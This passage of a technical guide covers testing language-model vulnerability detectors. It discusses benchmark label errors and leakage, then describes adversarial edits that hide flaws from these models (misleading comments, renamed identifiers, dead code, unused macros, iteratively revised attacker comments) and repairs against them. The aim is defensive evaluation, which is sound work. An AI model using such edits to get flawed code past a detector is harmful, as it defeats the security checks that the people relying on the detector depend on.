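| Model | All 100, no comments (%) | The 30, no comments (%) | The 30, invented sign-offs (%) | The 30, false technical arguments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
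| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

Every attack appears to help detection when compared with the first column, but none does when compared with the second, which covers the same samples as the attacks. The false technical arguments seem to raise Opus's score by 1.7 points on the first comparison, but on the second they lowered it by 3.3 points, which is one missed flaw. Thornton recognises this bias and attributes most of the apparent improvement to it.

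It is unclear how easy the 30 samples were. The subset scores imply that the five commercial models had three misses in total on uncommented code, but the paper's list of the hardest samples records ten misses by those models on just three of the 30. One of those three samples is in Java, although Thornton describes the subset as containing no Java. A team that can run an expensive attack on only part of its test set should choose that part at random and compare the attack results with clean results on the same functions.

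### Wrong labels

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which functions ended up in the set. Suppose the detector has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%, but 10% of the functions labelled vulnerable are actually safe. Measured recall will be about $0.9\times 70\% + 0.1\times 20\% = 65\%$. A larger set with the same rate of labelling errors would give a narrower interval around 65%, which would eventually exclude the true recall of 70%.

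PrimeVul is the best-known attempt to clean up such data. Ding and colleagues merged four older datasets and removed functions that differed only in spacing. They kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the only one the fix changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They also trained models on older code and tested them on newer code. The dataset had 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones.

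A 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model trained on BigVul, one of the older datasets, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test set and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. The comparison became a standard warning about vulnerability benchmarks, but bad labels explain only part of the drop. The same model scored 18.05% on PrimeVul's test set after training on PrimeVul, so some of the drop came from training on one dataset and testing on another. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul's test set (less than 3%, compared with about 6% of BigVul), which lowers F1 by itself.

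Results on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions are stronger evidence. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both benign in 88.3%. By October 2026, the best single-model version of Lbath and Amini's detector got both right in 22.3% of pairs. When they asked the same models for a direct verdict, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower and close to chance. These models have about 30 billion parameters or more, so PrimeVul is still difficult even for models larger than most teams can run.

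*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked the labels by running the code. For each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets, a coding agent tried to rebuild the old version of the project, looked for an input that triggered the flaw, and tried the same input on the fixed version. The agent confirmed 92.2% of PrimeVul's labels but only 40.5% of BigVul's. It rejected 43.4% of BigVul's labels and left the rest undecided.

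One rejected group shows how the errors arise. A fix in the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Only one lacked the necessary size check, and the changes to the other three just added debugging messages.

When Zhang and Chen rescored an existing CodeT5 detector on the corrected BigVul labels, its recall stayed at 83%, but its precision fell from 94% to 48% and its F1 from 0.88 to 0.61. The detector had learned to reproduce the labelling errors, which were scored as correct on the original test set. The size of the fall is less certain, because the rescoring also dropped undecided functions and the agent checked only labels of "vulnerable". Some functions labelled benign may contain flaws, and alarms on those would be wrongly counted as false.

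Checking by hand isn't perfect either. Two earlier teams independently reviewed the same 70 BigVul functions and agreed on 77% of them, compared with about 49% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore $(0.771-0.489)/(1-0.489)=0.55$, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ding and colleagues' audits also used small samples. Their check of one of PrimeVul's labelling rules found 46 of 50 labels correct, which gives an interval of 81% to 97%. A team should have two people label each function separately and should also require an input that triggers the flaw.

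### Copies and training data

Duplicates make a test set smaller than it looks. Ding and colleagues found that developers often fix the same mistake in several functions in one commit. A detector that misses one of these will probably miss the others. If functions come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective size of the set is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

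If a test set has 100 flaws in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, it gives about as much information as 45 independent flaws. Testing each flaw in 20 versions doesn't increase that number, because the versions are copies of the same flaw.

If the team fine-tunes its model, the test set can also contain copies of functions in the training data. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in the BigVul dataset, and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, had exact copies in the same dataset's training data. Copies can also have opposite labels. Zhang and Chen compared function text across BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, ignoring comments and spacing, and found that about 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a benign label.

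A downloaded model's original training data, which the team can't inspect, may include public test functions. The usual precaution is to split the test set by date. *SIExBench* (2026), a test of automated repairs for leaks of sensitive information, has 105 flaws from before the latest training cutoff of the three models it tests and 56 from after it, and reports results for the two groups separately. *JavaVulBench* (2026) splits its test set separately for each model and asks users to report F1 on both the full set and the newer part.

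The evidence that leakage inflates vulnerability scores is mixed. Zibaeirad and Vieira found no consistent advantage on Linux kernel vulnerabilities that also appeared in the fine-tuning data. They estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples could not have helped, mostly because the training data gave the wrong weakness type or omitted the vulnerable function. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that other recent security benchmarks report limited effects from training cutoffs.

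Leakage could still distort an attack test. *RustMizan* (2026) deliberately fine-tuned three open models on its test set, which raised their F1 for locating vulnerable lines by 47 to 72 points. Editing the code without changing its behaviour then lowered their F1 by 44 to 77 points, probably because the models no longer recognised functions they had memorised. A team that saw such a drop might conclude that an attacker could easily fool its detector on new code, when the detector had only lost the benefit of memorisation.

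The same edits caused no comparable drop in four models without this extra training, so memorisation doesn't explain every successful edit. Comparing the drop on older and newer functions can help separate the two explanations, but only large differences are detectable in small groups. With 105 old flaws and 56 new ones, the margin of error on a difference between two rates near 50% is about 16 percentage points.

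A model can also find answers through its tools. In the *SIExBench* tests, one agent repaired 64 flaws while its model provider's web search was on and 58 after the researchers switched it off. A local detector should run without internet access during the test, and no repository it can search should contain the later fix.

### Code that is too easy or incomplete

Short synthetic programs like Thornton's give a tester close control, but their flaws may be unusually obvious. They can also contain accidental clues. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that patterns in the OWASP Benchmark let a model infer the weakness type without analysing the code.

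Real code can also contain shortcuts. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compared language models with a simple classifier that saw only numerical measurements of each function's code. The best language model had an F1 of 20.69% and the classifier 20.32%, while random guessing would score about 4%. A team should run a similar baseline on its own test set, because if a rule based on function length does almost as well as the detector, the clean score is poor evidence that the detector can analyse code.

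Missing context can cause the opposite problem, making the correct answer impossible to find. Zibaeirad and Vieira describe a kernel flaw in which the code used a true-or-false flag where it needed a counter. The function looks correct unless the reader also sees the flag's type, which is in another file. Zhang and Chen found a BigVul entry that contained 23 lines of a 129-line function and left out the faulty memory access. They also cite an earlier review of BigVul and DiverseVul whose reviewers judged 104 functions vulnerable but couldn't have decided any of them from the function alone.

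Including patched copies of the vulnerable code in the test set reveals a detector that flags everything, but it doesn't show how often the detector would flag everyday code. To measure that, the team can run the detector on 1,000 ordinary functions from its own projects and have someone review a sample of the alarms.

A small test set that covers many weakness types has too few examples of each. Thornton's 100 samples include 91 types, so most types have one example. The commercial models detected an average of 50% of the Java cryptography flaws, but the set had only four. Zibaeirad and Vieira likewise treat a 2.1-point difference involving a group of 17 samples as unreliable.

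### Attacks tuned on the test functions

An attacker can tailor an edit to a particular function, so the team may search for such edits on the test functions themselves. But if the team uses the test functions to choose a comment's wording or optimise a text that is meant to work on many functions, the success rate on those functions will overstate how well the attack works elsewhere.

Choosing the best of many attempts inflates the result even when no attempt has any effect. Suppose random variation makes the detector miss, on average, 10% of the flaws it previously found, or 7 of 70. If the team tries 20 wordings that have no effect, the most successful one will appear to hide about 12 flaws. The team should choose the wording on other functions, then run it once on the test set.

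Improvements to the detector need the same separation. Lbath and Amini made every design choice before using PrimeVul's test set. Their detector's accuracy was 60.0% on that set, down from 66.2% in cross-validation on the development data. They attribute the drop mainly to the test set's newer code. If a team keeps changing its prompt until the test score improves, the test is no longer independent.

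### A design for 200 functions

The most useful way to arrange the test set is to pair 100 vulnerable functions with their patched versions. This provides as many flaws as possible for the attack test and lets testers check whether the model also flags the nearly identical safe code whenever it flags a vulnerable function.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weakness types | Five that matter most in the organisation's code, with 20 pairs each |
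| Sources | One pair per commit, no near-copies, and no more than five pairs per project |
| Dates | At least half from fixes made after the model's training cutoff, or from private code that the team has not used for fine-tuning |
| Labels | Two independent reviewers, plus an input that triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version only |
| Patched versions | The security fix only, without unrelated changes |
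| Context and length | The same surrounding code and range of file sizes that the deployed detector receives |
| Attack development | Separate public functions for choosing wordings and optimising reusable text |
| Controls | A repeat run on unedited code, a simple baseline, and 1,000 ordinary functions |

PrimeVul is a reasonable source of C and C++ functions for developing attacks. Other languages may take more work, since *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the commonly used datasets are heavily biased towards C and C++.

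Finding triggering inputs will probably take the most effort. Zhang and Chen's agent took about 20 minutes per function, and the whole audit cost $60,000, or less than $2 per function. At that rate, doing this for 100 flaws would cost about $170. But the agent used Claude Opus 5, a hosted model, so an organisation that can't send its code to an outside service could use this method only for public code.

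If the team builds the set this way, its results can support some claims but not others.

| Claim | Can the set support it? |
|---|---|
| The attack hides many of the flaws that the detector finds | Yes. If it hides 28 of 70, the true rate is probably at least 29%. |
| The detector can distinguish vulnerable code from patched code | Yes, if the margin is large. With 30 pairs right and 10 backwards, $p$ is 0.002. With 21 right and 10 backwards, it is 0.07. |
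| The attack lowers recall | Usually, if the drop is 15 points or more. The test will miss many 10-point drops and most 5-point ones. |
| One detector finds more flaws than another | Only if they differ by a similar amount on the same functions. |
| The attack has no effect | No. The team can only give the largest drop that its interval allows. |
| The detector is robust | No. If none of 70 found flaws is hidden, the true rate could still be about 4%, and a different attack might do much better. |
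| The detector is weaker on one type of flaw | Only if the difference is very large, because 20 examples leave a margin of nearly 20 points. |
| Most alarms in daily use will be real | No. That also depends on how rare flaws are in the organisation's code. |
| The result applies to other languages or a new version of the model | No. The team has to test those separately. |

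## Repairs, retesting and the decision to deploy

If attacks hide most of the flaws that a detector would otherwise find, a team can try to repair the detector or use it where missed flaws do less harm. Researchers have tried cleaning the code first, running the model several times, retraining it and adding results from other tools. Most of these repairs stop one kind of attack but not another.

### Removing comments and compiler instructions

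Sun and colleagues deleted comments and preprocessor directives before the detector read the code. This stopped three of their five edit types (comments, disabled sections and unused macros), because the attacker's text never reached the model. The other two, renaming and dead code, still worked.

How much this helps depends on the detector. The following estimates assume that the directly optimised attacks described earlier work equally well on cleaned code. Dead code alone hid 97.5% of the flaws that CodeAstra had found, so CodeAstra's complete resistance would be at most 2.5% even after cleaning. StarCoder2-15B's main weakness was the unused macro. The two edit types that would remain after cleaning hid 16.3% and 32.9% of the flaws it had found, so cleaning would raise its complete resistance from 9.6% to at least 50%.

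Cleaning also changes answers on code that nobody has attacked, since 57% of the functions contained comments and 13% contained directives. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found 5% more flaws after cleaning. GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell from 36.2% to 29.8%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 54.4% to 56.2%. Some of these changes are improvements, but the team needs to rerun the detector on unattacked code to learn whether its own results got better or worse. Cleaning can also delete information that the detector needs. If it removes the macro that sets the size of `buf`, the model can't determine which names are too long.

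Thornton advises against removing comments, mainly because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when they were removed. This is weak evidence, because 89% was also the model's original rate on uncommented code. The model found four more flaws when the code had adversarial comments, which brought its rate to 93%, but that difference could easily be chance.

In the *ALIBI* experiments, a more selective repair gave the strongest protection on all four detectors. Before the detector ran, a second language model deleted the comments that the visible code couldn't confirm. However, a filter that saw only `set_name` would also delete a true comment saying that every caller limits the length, and the detector might then raise a false alarm. An attacker can also try to mislead the filter, because it is itself a language model.

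### Warning the model or running it more than once

An easier repair is to tell the model to distrust comments. When Thornton gave the five commercial models this warning, the number of flaws they missed because of adversarial comments fell from 14 to 4. A prompt that required the models to trace data through the code in fixed steps worked less well, and the models still missed 10.

Similar warnings gave little protection in the *ALIBI* experiments and sometimes made the attacks more successful. Telling the detector to judge the code before considering the comments didn't help much either. Thornton used fixed comments, whereas the *ALIBI* attacker revised its comments after each answer, so warnings may only work against attackers who don't adapt.

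A separate run on code without comments is harder to manipulate. One version in *ALIBI* gave the detector the result of that run before it read the commented code. This made the detectors substantially more robust where their design allowed it. Thornton instead ran each model with and without comments and counted an alarm from either run. Under that rule, a comment can't hide a flaw that the model finds in the uncommented code. This doubles the number of runs and produces more false alarms. If each run flags 20 of 100 benign functions, the two together flag between 20 and 40.

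Renaming attacks need a different repair. Sun and colleagues made five copies of each function, renamed up to two identifiers at random in each copy, and took a majority vote of the model's answers. The success rate of directly optimised renaming fell from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra, and from 16.3% to 14.6% on StarCoder2-15B. These reductions are small for a method that needs five times as many model calls.

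Sun and colleagues conclude that small random changes don't disturb the optimised names enough. A simpler explanation is that most copies probably still contained the attacker's name. If a function has ten names and each copy has two of them renamed at random, a given copy keeps the attacker's name 80% of the time, and at least three of five copies keep it 94% of the time. Sun and colleagues didn't test replacing every variable name with a neutral one, which would certainly remove the attacker's name but also any useful information in the other names.

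A language model could also rewrite the whole function before the detector processes it. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tests this idea against a different threat, triggers that an attacker plants during training. Rewriting removed most of the simple triggers, but the best of ten models disrupted only 48% of those built from behaviour-preserving edits. A team would also have to check that the rewriting hadn't repaired the flaw or added another.

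### Training on attacked code

Another option is to fine-tune the detector on attacked functions that are correctly labelled. Sun and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using all five edit types, and then optimised new attacks against the retrained model. They did not train on the functions used in the final test.

| Measure | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Found flaws hidden by renaming | 43.5 | 89.6 |
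| Found flaws hidden by comments | 42.0 | 0.2 |
| Found flaws hidden by disabled sections | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Found flaws hidden by unused macros | 65.5 | 16.9 |
| Found flaws hidden by dead code | 86.7 | 68.2 |
| Complete resistance | 0.13 | 3.88 |
| Clean recall | 31.0 | 24.7 |

Retraining nearly eliminated two weaknesses but roughly doubled the weakness to renaming, an increase much larger than the variation between runs on the original model. The share of all flaws that the detector finds under every attack (complete resistance multiplied by clean recall) rose from 0.04% to just under 1%, which still leaves the detector useless against this attacker. Removing comments and directives as well would raise complete resistance to about 10% at most, because renaming alone hides 89.6% of the flaws it finds in clean code.

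The model may have learned a shortcut from its training data. Every attacked function was labeled "vulnerable", and the 500 benign functions apparently had no adversarial edits, so the model could do well by treating odd text as a sign of a flaw. This shortcut would explain its near-perfect resistance to comments and disabled sections. It would also make the model flag benign functions that contain similar text, but Sun and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate after retraining. A team that tries this repair should edit both the vulnerable and the benign functions in its training data.

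### Adding static analysis

Static-analysis tools examine code without running it, by applying fixed rules or tracing how data moves through it. Thornton put the tools' findings in the prompt and asked the model to check them. This worked best of the four repairs in the study, which used four commercial models.

| Repair | Flaws detected (%) | Recovered, of 57 earlier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove comments | 93.2 | 17 |
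| Run with and without comments | 96.1 | 20 |
| Add static-analysis findings | 96.9 | 27 |
| Warn about suspicious comments | 95.1 | 0 |

The paper compares these rates with 92.5% for the unrepaired models, but that baseline can't come from the same tests. Warning about suspicious comments recovered none of the earlier misses, so it couldn't have raised the detection rate on those tests, yet its rate is 2.6 points above the baseline. Each repair had about 290 tests per model, and the baseline had at most 100. The extra tests probably include the 30 easier samples with more elaborate comments. These would account for part of every gain, so it is fairer to compare the repairs with each other than with the baseline.

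Even with the hints, the models missed some flaws, so their 96.9% was lower than a team would have scored by simply acting on the tools' findings. Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set. The keyword scoring could also have credited a model that named the suspected flaw only to dismiss it. Without a count of false alarms, it is unclear whether the hints made the models accept wrong findings.

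*LLMxCPG* uses static analysis earlier, to select the code that a model will classify. It builds a graph of how statements, data and control flow in a program depend on one another. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model writes a query that searches this graph for a suspicious path, such as one from a network packet's length to a memory copy. *LLMxCPG* then collects the code that influences that path, and a second 32-billion-parameter model labels this slice vulnerable or safe. Slicing cut one function from 85 lines to 18, and average reductions ranged from 68% to 91%.

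Slicing discards comments, so misleading ones can't affect the final label. Other edits gave mixed results on two test sets, PrimeVul and SVEN.

| Edit | F1 on PrimeVul | F1 on SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| None, or comments removed | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Parameters renamed | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Dead code added | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Code moved into a separate function | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The highest PrimeVul score is misleading. Moving the code raised recall from 45% to 68%, but false alarms on the 40 safe functions rose from 0 to 13.

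The researchers applied these edits to the slices, whereas an attacker would edit the original program. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether slicing would have removed the dead code, or whether an edit could make the first model search for the wrong thing. The search is a weak point. Three experts examined 25 wrong answers and found that 40% of the queries had targeted a different weakness and another 32% had left out necessary context. *LLMxCPG* also covers only memory flaws and needs two models larger than most of the teams discussed here can run. Its alarm threshold ranged from 0.19 to 0.59 across datasets, so a team would have to reset it using labelled examples of its own code.

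### Attacking the repaired detector

Rerunning saved attacks is quick, but it only shows whether the repair stops attacks prepared on the old version. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) gives an example from code search, a related task in which a model finds code that matches a description. Fine-tuning cut an old attack's effect on the model's similarity scores by 90%, from 39.90 to 4.00. A new attack prepared on the fine-tuned model had an effect of 34.70, only 13% less than the old attack had before fine-tuning.

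A retest should replay the old attacks and also search for new ones against the repaired model. The *ALIBI* experiments first replayed the old comments against a repaired detector, then let the attacker revise them for five rounds. The new search should get at least as many queries or optimisation steps as the original one.

Even then, a low attack success rate can mean the search for attack text failed. On the original Llama model, comment text transferred from another model hid more flaws than text Sun and colleagues optimised on Llama itself. They don't report trying the transferred text on the retrained model, so the 0.2% in the table could partly reflect a poor search.

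The team should also retest on functions it didn't use to design or choose the repair, since a detector adjusted until it passes on 100 particular flaws may have improved only on those.

Complete resistance alone can make a bad repair look successful. In the worked example, the detector finds 70 of 100 flaws in the clean run and 24 under every attack. Suppose a repair cuts the clean-run count to 30 and leaves the other count at 24. Complete resistance rises from 34% (24 of 70) to 80% (24 of 30), even though the detector finds 40 fewer flaws in the clean run and no more under attack. Worst-case recall, the share of all flaws found under every attack, stays at 24%, so it does not show a false improvement.

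### Setting the thresholds

A team should write down the lowest recall, the highest false-positive rate and the lowest worst-case recall it will accept before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can usually find a reason to accept them. It needs both recall thresholds because a detector can do well on one and very badly on the other, as CodeAstra did.

The thresholds should depend on how much work the detector will create and how much harm a missed flaw can cause. Suppose an organisation's 30 developers change 500 functions a week, 10 of which contain a flaw. The detector from the 200-function example has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%. If it performs equally well on the organisation's code, it will find 7 of the 10 flaws each week and raise 98 false alarms. Under the worst attack, it will find two or three of the flaws.

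The team is considering three roles:

| | Adviser | Second opinion beside static analysis | Sole gate | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on an alarm | The developer | A security engineer | Software that blocks the change | – |
| Lowest recall | 50% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Highest false-positive rate | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Lowest worst-case recall | None | 15% | 80% | 24% |
| Decision | Accept | Reject for now | Reject | – |

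These thresholds are illustrative. The adviser's 30% comes from a limit of five false alarms per developer per week. The engineer has about eight hours a week and needs ten minutes per alarm, which allows about 50 false alarms, or 10%. At 2%, the gate would block about ten safe changes a week.

To allow for sampling error, the team compares each threshold with the less favourable end of the 95% interval, which is 60% for recall, 29% for the false-positive rate and 17% for worst-case recall. The detector narrowly qualifies as an adviser. It fails as a second opinion only because of its false alarms, so the team could make it less sensitive and test it again. A sample of 100 benign functions is too small to approve any detector as the sole gate under these rules, because even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

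### What each role risks

A model that only advises developers needs no minimum worst-case recall as long as they review the code as carefully as they did before. If they start approving code because the model didn't flag it, they are using the model as a gate even though it hasn't met the thresholds for one.

A second opinion can add to the static analyser's findings or filter them, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose the analyser finds 50 of the 100 flaws and the model finds 70, with 40 found by both. Under attack, the model finds 24, of which the analyser also finds 14, assuming that the edits don't affect the analyser.

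| Rule | Flaws found in the clean run | Flaws found under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 50 | 50 |
| Report an alarm from either | 80 | 60 |
| Report an alarm only if both agree | 40 | 14 |

If an alarm from either the model or the scanner is enough to flag code, an attack on the model can hide only the flaws that the scanner would miss. Letting the model dismiss the scanner's findings reduces false alarms, but an attacker who misleads the model can then hide flaws that the scanner would have reported. The team should also run the scanner on the edited code, because replacing `strcpy` with a loop might get past a fixed rule too.

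When a model is the only check on code, every flaw it misses goes through unless someone finds it later. Sun and colleagues consider CodeAstra and GPT-5-mini questionable in this role even without an attacker, because both models flagged more than half of the benign functions. A scanner that can run commands can also be attacked itself, as the AI Now Institute showed with two commercial coding agents, and F1 doesn't measure that risk.

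### A model that only explains

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, describe Tantular Cyber, a tool that gives the model an even smaller role than adviser. Two static analysers decide what to report, and a local language model explains the findings in Indonesian if the user asks. The model can't add, change or remove findings, so a misleading comment can't make it hide one, though the comment might still lead it to write an explanation that persuades the developer to ignore a finding.

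On 33 synthetic Python cases, the two analysers found 43 of 47 flaws and raised 8 false alarms at 31 safe locations. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 36 of the flaws. The second analyser, which follows values from one function to another, found seven more without adding a false alarm. These results come from a small set of cases that the developers wrote, and the analysers have known limitations, such as very long chains of function calls.

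The explanations were less reliable. Only 57% referred solely to code the model had been shown, compared with 95% for Qwen3 8B. Ghifiardi and Rachman later couldn't reproduce the 57% figure because they hadn't kept the individual answers.

Before trying a shorter prompt, they set a rule for accepting changes. The shorter prompt appeared to raise the share of grounded explanations from 56% to 72%, but part of the gain came from eight explanations that cited no code and so were left out of the calculation. Counting those as failures gives 65%. The shorter prompt also made the repair advice worse in 12 cases and better in none, so they rejected it under the rule. Without the rule, they might have accepted it because of the apparent 16-point gain.

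Ghifiardi and Rachman's protocol for the next round of changes is stricter. An independent evaluator fixes the thresholds before any results exist and keeps the test cases from the people who propose changes. The scanners' report must stay identical, and no safety check may get worse on balance. A change that passes these checks becomes the default only if the lower end of the interval for its improvement exceeds the threshold. If only the estimate exceeds it, the change becomes an option that users can choose. Otherwise it stays in research. They haven't run this protocol yet, so it is a useful template, but there is no evidence that it produces better models. A team could apply the same rules to a detector by adding worst-case recall.

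### When to test again

The following changes require another test:

| Change | Reason to retest | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including any fine-tuning | Retraining Llama 3.1 8B roughly doubled the success of renaming | Clean run, saved attacks and new attacks |
| Quantisation | It made CodeBERT much easier to mislead with some renaming attacks | The same tests on the compressed file |
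| Prompt | Tantular Cyber's shorter prompt improved one measure and worsened another | Clean run, saved attacks and comments revised against the new prompt |
| Programming language | Thornton's commercial models found 13 points fewer flaws in Java than in Python | A new test set in that language |
| Context length, or the way the program splits files | Longer inputs can hide flaws, and shorter limits can cut them off | Flaws at several positions in files of the new length |

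The Java gap came mostly from a few difficult kinds of flaw, so the effect of switching programming languages is hard to predict from the language alone. Some changes are harmless, such as a smaller context window in Tantular Cyber, which produced identical answers, but Ghifiardi and Rachman knew that only because they had run the comparison.

The model can also change without anyone intending it. During one of Ghifiardi and Rachman's tests, the program that served their local models automatically converted two model files the first time it loaded them. The first answers came from the old files and the rest from the new ones. The test log had recorded the files only at the start, so it listed the wrong versions. They now plan to record a fingerprint of the model file with every answer and exclude any run in which the fingerprint changes. A deployed detector needs the same check, with an alert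 that suspends its approval until the team has tested the new file.
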